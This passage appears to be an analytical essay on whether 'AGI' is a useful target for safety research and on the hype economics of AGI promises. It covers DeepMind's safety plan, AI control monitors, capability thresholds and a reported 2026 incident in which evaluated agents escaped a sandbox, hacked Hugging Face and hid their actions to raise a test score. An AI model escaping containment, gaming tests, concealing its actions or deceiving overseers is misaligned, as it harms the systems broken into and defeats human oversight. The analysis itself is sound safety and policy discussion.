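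The argument for using AGI as a target for safety research has three premises. The first is that some dangers come from generality, because a system that can plan, carry skills from one domain to another and do AI research could cause harm that a narrow system could not. The second is that safeguards take years to develop, so researchers have to start before such systems exist. The third is that researchers need a description of what they are preparing for before they can start.

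### Dangers that come from generality

Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, as a test, researchers at a small American drug company set a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated designs for about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. But the model could only generate designs, so anyone who wanted a weapon would have had to find the other necessary skills elsewhere.

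A general system could supply the missing skills. Suppose a harmful project needs five skills, and failure at any one of them ruins it. A person with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four and a 10% chance at the fifth has about a 7% chance overall. If an AI system raises the fifth to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%. Different people lack different skills, so a system that is good at many things can help more of them. The example also implies that a system with uneven abilities may look fairly harmless until its last serious weakness disappears.

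Broad ability matters even more if a system acts on its own. In *Misalignment or misuse*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use "AGI" for future AI agents with general intelligence, possibly in robot bodies. They argue that such agents could cause a catastrophe if they were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a terrorist.

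The ability to do AI research is a special case because a system that was good at little else could still help to build successors that were good at many things. This danger therefore starts with one specific ability, which may later lead to generality.

### Why researchers cannot wait for evidence

Google DeepMind has published a detailed plan based on the second premise, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the way engineers make most technologies safe, which Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate". A company releases a product in stages, watches for problems and fixes them. Shah and colleagues prefer this method for most risks, because premature rules can remove benefits without preventing much harm.

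Waiting to observe a harm before addressing it fails for severe harm, which they define as an incident serious enough to significantly harm humanity. The first such incident would already do too much damage. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation.

But researchers who take precautions early have little evidence to guide them, and they may spend years on a safeguard that turns out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They compromise by working now on risks whose underlying capabilities they can foresee and deferring the rest.

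Deferring a risk is safe only if the relevant capabilities don't arrive suddenly. The plan therefore assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large jumps in general capability. Because this assumption limits how much AI improves for a given amount of effort rather than in a given month, years of progress could still happen in a short time if AI systems take over much of AI research.

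The plan makes four other assumptions:

- Developers will keep using roughly the current methods.
- Capabilities will not stop at the human level.
- The timing is very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible.
- AI systems that automate research could speed up their own development.

Because time may be short, Shah and colleagues favour safeguards that a company could quickly add to its existing training methods. They accept that this leaves out slower research that might eventually offer stronger guarantees.

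### What DeepMind's plan covers

Shah and colleagues are preparing for a system at level 4 of Morris and colleagues' scale, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They rename this level "Exceptional AGI" and divide the risks into four areas.

| Risk area | What happens | Example | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with the system, against the developer's intent | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with its help | Yes |
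| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | It gives overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | No, because ordinary safety engineering should deal with most of them |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | People gradually lose control over their institutions | No, because they often need new norms or institutions |

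To prevent misuse, a developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as finding serious flaws in software. If it does, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, restricts who can use it, watches for abuse and protects the model's files from theft. A "red team" then tests these defences by trying to get past them.

Misalignment is harder to address because a system may become more capable than the people who check its work. The plan addresses this with "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help their overseers judge the work. For example, two copies of a model could show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Ideally, each copy would expose any subtle error the other hid. The developer trains the model on these judgements and looks for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly.

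A second line of defence, called AI control, assumes that this training has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. A cheap automated monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

### How much of the plan depends on the definition

Very little of this requires a definition of AGI. Shah and colleagues say that different harms depend on different capabilities, so they cannot name one level at which the risks will appear. They use level 4 "for illustrative purposes" and say that the four risk areas apply to AI in general. The measures against misuse target particular dangerous capabilities, and amplified oversight addresses a gap between a system and its overseers. That gap can exist even when the system isn't general. For example, the paper cites a move by AlphaGo, which can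 only play Go, as an output that people would struggle to judge.

The definition has more effect on the plan's scope. Level 4 is well above most people but below superintelligence, which the plan leaves for later. The plan also leaves out "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns during use.

One of the reasons Shah and colleagues gave for leaving out goal drift now looks weaker. They thought AI systems would lag behind people for a long time at learning new things during use, and they cited the ARC-AGI benchmark. Astra has since done well on later versions of that benchmark. High scores do not show that a model's goals will drift, and they gave other reasons for deferring the problem. But they also advised monitoring this kind of learning, and the results are a good reason to look at the risk again. That warning came from measuring one ability, without anyone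 having to decide whether Astra was an AGI.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Many people who worry about AI are more concerned about the systems that DeepMind's plan leaves out. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

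The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. People with such different politics could agree on the short statement partly because it leaves the details open.

The word "superintelligence" can describe what the ban is meant to prevent, but a government would need more detail to enforce it. A regulator cannot wait until a system outperforms all humans, because by then the company would already have developed it. The law would need to specify earlier signs for inspectors to look for, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves.

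Some people in the industry now treat the prospect as immediate. In 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that this prompted new calls in Congress for a ban.

### Broader substitutes for AGI

Safety researchers have proposed several replacements for the term AGI, some of which are no more precise. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term defines AI by its consequences and leaves open what kind of system would produce them. This makes it a poor warning sign, because nobody can confirm that a system meets the definition until the change has happened.

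Dario Amodei described the system in more detail when he defined "powerful AI" in an essay of October 2024. He meant a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can spend days or weeks on a task by itself. He also supposed that a company could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The number of copies matters for planning because a million can do damage that one could not, yet most definitions of AGI ignore it. However, "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is no easier to test than "general intelligence".

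### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a measurement instead of a definition. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

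Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success at a 15-minute task and a 20% chance at a four-hour task. Someone who needs at least 80% reliability can therefore rely on the model only for tasks of up to about 15 minutes.

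Time horizons suit the second premise well because planners can plot them against time and estimate how long they have to prepare. But a horizon measured on software may not hold for other work, and METR's original set had few tasks longer than a working day, which makes the method least precise for the strongest models. A horizon also does not distinguish a day of harmless programming from a day of breaking into computers, so planners need other tests to learn which dangers to prepare for.

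### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds address particular dangers. In the method Shah and colleagues describe, a developer decides what level of capability would make a certain kind of misuse possible, links that level to a score on a set of tests, and prepares safeguards before it expects a model to reach that level. Several frontier developers have thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research.

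OpenAI paused work on Astra in the summer of 2026 over a "critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The concern was that the model could create working attacks on undiscovered software flaws. OpenAI could make this decision without settling whether Astra was an AGI.

Thresholds only cover dangers that someone has thought of. DeepMind accepts this limit in its plan, which works for misuse only if researchers identify a risk before it causes severe harm. Identifying risks in time is harder with general systems because people keep finding new uses for them. Separate thresholds can also miss a dangerous combination of abilities that aren't alarming individually, as in the example of the five skills. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to keep a broad idea like AGI in mind when they draw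 up the list, even if they don't use it to decide when safeguards apply.

### Automated AI research

Many people at the frontier developers now treat automated AI research as the most important threshold. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) writes that AI research will soon be automated end to end, and that this would make the future almost impossible to forecast. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he knows a great deal about the subject and also has a financial interest in it. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a later issue of his newsletter, presents policy proposals for managing this automation, including making developers more open about it, helping governments understand it, and finding ways to verify what other countries are doing.

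On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, quoted by Willison (2026), is for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request does not mention AGI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories want the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause. They include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

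"Automated AI development" also has borderline cases. For example, a model may write most of a laboratory's code while people choose every experiment. But a company can record which parts of its research people still do, and an outside auditor could check the records. The target also fits the signatories' worry that automation could shorten the time available for safety work, so for this danger it is a better target than AGI.

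### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed a security breach. Hundreds of agents that it was evaluating had escaped from a locked environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally", and that society might need AI development to slow down while it strengthened its defences.

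Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that users had received an altered version of its software. The breach was serious but fell far short of what DeepMind calls severe harm in its plan.

The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which counted ChatGPT as an AGI, would also count Sol, but there was no general agreement that Sol or the prototype was one. OpenAI says that the prototype was mainly responsible, that the company never intended to release it, and that the models were running without the cyber safeguards used in its products. Rules that applied only once a model met an agreed definition of AGI would therefore have had no effect, nor would a capability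 threshold that applied only at release.

People who prefer specific targets can point out that the danger came from one recognisable ability, breaking into computers, in agents whose access OpenAI had failed to limit. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

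Safety researchers who worry about AGI can reply that the attack took more than skill at hacking. The agents exchanged messages, worked together over several days and tried to hide what they had done, all for a test score. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that events followed much the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over and didn't see people as obstacles. Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers should probably slow down now.

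Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps would be. The agents were also only searching for test answers, and a plan to seize power would have met far more resistance.

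Opinions about the danger of AI do not depend much on opinions about the label "AGI". Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks we may already have something like AGI. Yet in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he calls AI's existential risk "a made-up risk" and puts it in the same class as an alien landing. Christiano's warning rests on what the agents did and how developers train them, so it would be just as urgent if nobody had ever used the term AGI.

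The attack supports the second premise of the safety argument more than the third. OpenAI needed reliable controls before July 2026, and waiting for general agreement that AGI had arrived would have been a mistake. But the controls it lacked, such as secure test environments and monitoring, would have been worth having however the system was described.

### The programme of *AI as Normal Technology*

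Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a rival way to prepare in April 2025, the same month as DeepMind's plan. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

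The newsletter version of *AI as Normal Technology*, published in AI Snake Oil, predicts that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs, and calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". It recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to adapt to shocks and recover from them. It warns that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the likely problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

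Their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects an increase in capability to an effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. People can intervene at many points along the chain, so the speed of development matters less. Even an AI that improved its own design would face outside limits, such as laws and the need for permission to act. The guide also says that keeping AI under control without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

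The guide describes Narayanan and Kapoor's plans to turn their agent leaderboard, HAL, into an early warning system that reports when AI agents cross capability thresholds in different fields. They prefer this to watching for AGI because they doubt that anyone would recognise AGI even after it had arrived.

### Replies from safety researchers

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that society should not prepare for risks that are still some way off. The last thesis contradicts the second premise of the safety argument. But if a safeguard takes five years to develop and the danger is three years away, work on it is already late, however speculative the danger seems.

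*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to a different step, the inference that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs if its effects arrive gradually. The paper is right that this does not follow logically. A business may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI agents, but an agent could break into its computers before then.

The Hugging Face attack was a problem for the thesis that risks arise at deployment, because it was carried out mainly by a prototype that OpenAI had not released. In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field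 such as cybersecurity. They still say that known methods would have prevented this attack, but they now describe AI control as an unsolved problem that needs much more investment, a considerable change from a year earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that other parts of their view held up. People discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, as their "continuity hypothesis" predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people mostly hear about the agents that failed to hide their behaviour. As Cotra warned, later agents could hide it better.

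The update also moves closer to the safety researchers' views on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for standards that would change how AI companies manage risk. They favour defences against specific threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says existential threats are a valid thing to worry about and that he is glad people study them.

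The main remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on control. Narayanan and Kapoor think an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. Shah and colleagues include both in their plan but explain why control may not be enough. Control can't make a system do its best work, even when it stops the system from causing a disaster. If AI systems take over the research on making their successors safe, a misaligned system could sabotage it, and people might not notice because new research is hard to check.

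This matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI systems may soon design much more capable successors has good reason to spend more on alignment, whatever they think of the term AGI.

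## How promises of AGI work in the industry

Most safety work on advanced AI could go ahead without the term AGI. Companies have relied on the term more heavily, using it to raise money, recruit staff and win over governments. The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a future technology shape funding, alliances and policy in the present, whether or not they come true.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

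The field's central idea is that promises turn into requirements. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) traced this at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations about a research project shaped its agenda and protected it. In membrane technology, which uses thin filters to separate substances, a community formed around what the filters might do. The largest case was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

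Harro van Lente and colleagues later described the steps in more detail, in a passage quoted in *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017). In their account, expectations attract "necessary allies", such as investors, regulators and users, and then help to build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". By 2006 the field was established enough to be presented in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which van Lente co-wrote.

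The history of AGI fits these steps fairly well. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it described the possible benefits of human-level AI as "hard to fathom" and the possible damage as equally hard to imagine. It later attracted money and allies, including Microsoft, which announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, and SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls the SoftBank round the largest that a private technology start-up had ever raised. Investors on that scale expect results, so OpenAI had to keep releasing stronger models and find the computing power to train them.

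Eventually, people who had made no promises about AGI had to plan around it too. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank with close ties to the military, have compared AGI to nuclear technology, and others in policy circles warn of an arms race with China. Supporters of Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre project that President Trump endorsed, justify it partly by the need to stay ahead. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises of this kind can make a new technology seem necessary. The AI Now Institute finds the same reasoning in talk of AGI, since each company can say that another will build the system if it does not.

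A race can make people spend on the wrong approach even when the promised technology is achievable. High-definition television did arrive, but digital systems beat the analogue ones that Japan and Europe had spent heavily on. Similarly, even if AGI is possible, the current data centres could be a poor way to reach it.

Nerlich warns that the word "promise" has two senses. In ordinary speech, a promise obliges the person who makes it to keep it. Sociologists of technology usually mean that a technology has potential and that talking about this potential leads people to act. Most statements about AGI are promises only in the second sense. If Sam Altman predicts AGI and it never comes, he has made a mistake but has not broken his word, although the people who built power stations in the meantime will still have to pay for them.

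### Nine kinds of uncertainty

Most hype is short-lived. A company announces a breakthrough, investors rush in before the opportunity closes, and disappointment often follows. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for a promise so large and so far in the future that it is nearly impossible to check now, which lets it keep attracting money and attention. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in statements by people who lead or influence the development of AGI, four about the technology itself and five about its consequences.

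| Uncertainty | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What counts as AGI | Researchers disagree about how much generality is desirable |
| Application | What people would use it for | Demis Hassabis expects it to help cure diseases and find new sources of energy |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Leaders of the field give dates several years apart |
| Value | How it would make money | OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a company with capped profits |
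| Governance | Who should control it | Altman warned the US Senate of its dangers, while the investor Marc Andreessen opposes regulation |
| Economic | Who would gain and who would lose | Altman expects many goods to become much cheaper, while others expect job losses |
| Geopolitical | Which country would lead | Policy analysts warn of a race between the United States and China |
| Existential | Whether it would save or destroy humanity | Ben Goertzel imagines people uploading their minds, while Eliezer Yudkowsky fears extinction |
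| Ethical | Whether people have a duty to build it or to hold back | Andreessen calls preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder" |

People fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, which are imagined technologies that scientists, engineers or companies describe as if they were real or certain to become real, for example in a technical paper, a forecast or a prototype. Audiences don't recognise them as fiction because they come with the authority of science. The person describing such a technology may believe in it, so the fiction isn't necessarily a lie. Fictions are also easier to produce than facts, since an executive needs only an afternoon to describe a machine that cures every disease.

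Fears about AGI can attract money just as hopes can. Altman has warned about the dangers of AGI and co-founded Worldcoin, which offers an identity and financial system for a world with advanced AI. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that this puts the problem and the solution inside the same group of businesses. Before ChatGPT made pessimistic stories about AI widely familiar, Audétat (2022) asked in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* why they spread so well.

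Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but elsewhere he describes its feasibility as controversial, and he doesn't show that it is impossible. His theory could drop this assumption without losing much, because a promise can attract money whether or not it is feasible. A more serious gap is that he analyses what leaders say, but not why investors invest. Some may have invested in OpenAI because they expected AGI, others because ChatGPT already had a very large number of users. He also gets the order of events wrong in his account of how public alarm spread in 2023, placing the Future of Life Institute's March letter, which called for a pause in training the largest models, six days after a Senate hearing in May.

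### How the promise survives missed dates

A promise of AGI is hard to test because the date, the definition and the evidence can all change. A narrow promise is easy to test. If someone had promised in 1921 that insulin would keep diabetic children alive, doctors would soon have known whether it did.

In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a phrase loose enough to cover both March 2030 (2,000 days) and 2038 (5,000 days). His January 2025 prediction that AI agents would soon join the workforce was more precise and has at least partly come true, since many programmers now use agents.

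Belsunces Gonçalves argues that changing predictions often reflect funding cycles and competition. However, his examples come from several different people, so they mostly show disagreement. Showing that a date has slipped requires two predictions from the same person, such as Elon Musk's. In April 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. In June 2025, according to Romero (2025) in *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI*, he said that superintelligence would arrive "next year for sure", which put the goal about as far away as it had been fourteen months earlier.

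The definition of success also changes. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, notes that the milestone was once beating the world chess champion and later became producing text. This was partly because Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could play superb chess without general ability. Sceptics also move milestones when, after a computer does a task, they decide that the task never needed intelligence.

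The AI Now Institute identifies a third way the promise survives. Companies present the successes of language models as progress towards AGI, but when the same models make things up, defenders can say that AGI will be a new kind of system without that problem. If successes count as evidence and failures don't, no result can count against the promise. A fair test would require defenders to say in advance which failures would make them less confident.

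Even so, missing a deadline does not prove that a goal is impossible. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

### Why vagueness attracts support

Different groups can support AGI because each means something different by it. An investor may be thinking of a company that earns hundreds of billions of dollars, and an engineer may be thinking of one of the hardest problems in science. An official may want an advantage over China, while a safety researcher is preparing for a machine that people could lose control of. They would probably argue if they had to agree on a specification. As long as nobody asks for one, the investor supplies money, the engineer supplies expertise, the official provides permits and public funds, and the safety researcher offers the expert opinion that the technology would be powerful.

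Each group's support also encourages the others. When governments plan for AGI, investing in it looks safer, and large investments then make government planning look more necessary. Safety advocates can unintentionally contribute, because their warnings also advertise the product's power, but that doesn't make the warnings insincere or wrong.

An investor can back an AGI company without thinking AGI is likely. Venture capital firms fund many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to make up for the rest. SoftBank's 2025 funding round valued OpenAI at $300 billion. If AGI would make the company worth $10 trillion, a 3% chance of AGI would be worth $300 billion, ignoring the long wait and the gains shared with later investors. Nobody knows whether the $10 trillion and 3% figures are right, and a vaguer goal makes it easier to choose figures that justify the price.

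The vagueness of the term "AGI" becomes a problem when its supporters have to act on it together, as OpenAI and Microsoft found when they put it in a contract. The vagueness also makes it harder for a company to show its engineers whether they are getting closer to AGI.

### A marketing term, an argument or a conspiracy theory?

The journalist Brian Merchant explains AGI in the most commercial terms in *AI Generated Business*, a December 2024 report from the AI Now Institute. According to the institute's summary, companies such as OpenAI first used the term as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and eventually surpass people, and it later became "central to their marketing efforts". Mocle (2025) similarly calls AGI a marketing tool and investment pitch in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for investors. She notes that AI companies received 46.4% of the total value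 of venture capital deals in 2024.

Merchant is probably right about the order of events. In 2015 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product, although it needed donors and staff. But Mocle's figure is weak evidence of how much AGI contributed, because it covers all AI companies, including many that have no interest in AGI and sell software for reading invoices or medical scans. Her other figure, the $197 billion that five technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2024, has the same problem, because those companies also rent computing power to ordinary businesses.

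The AI Now Institute argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use the promise of a sufficiently powerful future machine to justify almost any present harm, including the damage data centres do to the climate. The institute adds that companies selling earlier technical fixes at least had to demonstrate how they would work, whereas supporters of AGI often say only that a superior intelligence will find the answer.

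This is a fair description of some arguments, and there is a specific mistake in them. Suppose a project costs C and AGI would be worth V. A supporter who can make V as large as they like can always make it larger than C. But the project is worth its cost only if

Δp × V > C

where Δp is the amount by which the project raises the probability of getting AGI. If AGI were worth $100 trillion, Stargate's $500 billion would have to raise that probability by at least half a percentage point. The supporter therefore has to show what this project contributes, however wonderful AGI would be.

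The claim describes the public debate less accurately, because AGI has not ended the argument. Opponents of the technology use the same reasoning, but they start from a very large possible loss. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, calls for a prohibition partly out of concern that the technology could cause human extinction. The prospect of AGI cannot settle the question for either side when people can use it to justify both building the machine as fast as possible and banning it.

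In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory in *MIT Technology Review*. The comparison works best for how people respond to failed predictions. When a predicted event does not happen, committed conspiracy believers can change the date or treat the failure as further evidence. Some people who expect AGI have also moved their dates without becoming noticeably less confident.

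The comparison is poor in other respects. A typical conspiracy theory claims that powerful people are hiding something that has already happened. The companies pursuing AGI announce what they are doing, and outsiders can test many of the results and decline to endorse the largest claims, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Someone who sincerely expects AGI may be overconfident, or belong to a group where everyone thinks the same, without believing anything like a conspiracy theory.

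### From AGI to superintelligence and profitable tokens

By the summer of 2025 some leaders were becoming less keen on the term AGI, and Romero collected examples in August. Altman had criticised the term, and Eric Schmidt had co-written an essay warning that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and could let China get ahead in using existing AI. Meta was working on "personal superintelligence". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had told a trade show in January that he was already "surrounded by superintelligence".

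Romero thinks the industry wanted to get rid of AGI because it had become an obstacle to making money. He gives this explanation a 75 to 80% chance of being right, admits he has only "breadcrumbs" to support it, and says it may sound like a conspiracy theory. Later events support only part of it, since Altman and Greg Brockman still disagreed about the word when OpenAI released Astra a year later.

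A simpler explanation for the move to "superintelligence" is that a promise becomes less useful as it comes closer to being kept. AGI worked well as a distant goal. Once some people began to say that it had arrived, companies had to either announce it and explain why the world looked much the same, or deny it and explain what was missing. "Superintelligence" avoids this problem by setting a more distant goal.

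The term "superintelligence" can serve nearly all the purposes that "AGI" did. It gives investors the prospect of a larger payoff, officials a stronger reason to worry about rivals, safety researchers a greater danger to prepare for, and engineers an even harder problem to solve. It also has borderline cases, especially if "personal superintelligence" means a very good assistant.

Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" is somewhat different because it is detailed enough for people to check parts of it. His timeline is less specific. In October 2024 he wrote that such a system could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, which rules out very little because it sets no latest date.

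Huang proposed a bigger change in August 2026, on an investor call about Nvidia's results. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right* quotes him saying that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI", and that such milestones are "kind of senseless at this point". He would rather ask whether AI is doing useful work and "generating profitable tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge customers by the token.

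Profitable tokens are a poor substitute for AGI as a promise, because an accountant can check each quarter whether the tokens made a profit. They don't suggest a new era for humanity and would not persuade a government to change its laws. But they suit Nvidia very well, since it earns its money from the chips that produce them. TechRadar objects that profit is a bad test of whether AI is good for people, since scams are profitable too. It gives the example of a company that replaces its employees with a model that is 30% as good and costs 10% as much.

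Promises about AI can have these effects without today's terminology. In the 1980s, before anyone used the term AGI, the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to the AI Now Institute, the programme promised general advances in AI, and its supporters were worried about Japan. It failed to meet its goals. If the industry stopped using the term AGI, another phrase could attract the same money, rivalry and hope.

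### What the promise has delivered

Defenders of the industry can point out that many leaders believed in AGI before there was much money in it. Shane Legg, for example, worked on the idea years before he co-founded DeepMind, when it was more likely to damage a researcher's reputation than to make anyone rich. Even Romero, who thinks most of the industry's leaders never believed in AGI, makes an exception for Hassabis.

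This is strong evidence about Legg and Hassabis but weaker evidence about people who arrived later. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Altman spent much of his career in venture capital. He therefore knew how to pitch an idea, though this doesn't show that he is insincere. Investors may also favour believers, because people who really expect to change the world are more persuasive than people who are pretending. An industry could therefore be full of sincere people and still owe much of its growth to how well their beliefs help them raise money.

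The industry has also delivered a great deal. In March 2025 Mocle wrote that generative AI was not profitable, that most American industries hardly used it, and that progress from scaling had levelled off. Since then, the leading companies' revenue has grown several times over, and models have improved far more than predicted by those who expected a plateau. Mocle could reply that some of the improvement came from new training methods, not just more computing power, and that high revenue is not the same as profit. Even so, investors who believed the companies in early 2025 got something for their money.

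This success is consistent with the critics' theory, because the promise helped to bring it about. Expectations attracted money, which bought the chips that helped to produce better models. The success also doesn't show that the largest promises will come true. A language model that writes good software is a valuable product, but the promise of abundance for everyone is as untested as it was in 2015.

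A third reply is that every new technology depends on expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, consider them crucial to ventures in science and technology, especially before a product has shown its value and while it still needs investment. Rehak points out that the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 proposal for research funding. If making promises to raise money were enough to discredit a technology, the critics would also have to reject vaccines and railways.

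Critics need to show that the promise of AGI is unusual, and it is in one respect, because companies choose their own definitions of AGI and can change them. A company developing a vaccine has to decide before its main trial what result will count as success. If the vaccine fails, the investors lose money and everyone knows why. The lack of a fixed test for AGI would matter less if only investors bore the risk, but governments and communities are also making long-term plans based on the same promise.

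### How to tell belief from salesmanship

Executives' public statements about AGI are very weak evidence of sincerity, because sincere and cynical executives would say much the same things. Suppose that 95% of sincere executives and 90% of cynical ones say that AGI is near. Someone who initially thinks an executive is 50% likely to be sincere should raise that only to 51% after hearing the claim. Now suppose that 40% of sincere executives but only 10% of cynical ones would hold back a profitable product because they thought it was too dangerous. Seeing an executive do this would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

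These numbers are invented, but they show why the best evidence is behaviour that costs money. OpenAI's pause in work on Astra in the summer of 2026 is some evidence, since a delay gives competitors time to catch up, but a company worried only about lawsuits or its reputation might have done the same. A researcher who turns down a much larger salary to work on AGI, or who gives up valuable shares to warn against it, provides clearer evidence.

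Comparing what people tell different audiences can also help show whether they believe their claims. Altman has said that AGI could arrive and the world would go on "in mostly the same way", and also that its impact on science may surpass everything else. He may believe both, since science could change quickly while daily life changed slowly. A company would give stronger evidence of insincerity if it told the public that AGI was two years away but budgeted for ten years in which nothing unusual happened. Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain internal budgets. American courts often decline to punish vague optimism in statements to investors, which lawyers call "puffery", so vague claims about AGI have some legal protection whether or not the speaker believes them.

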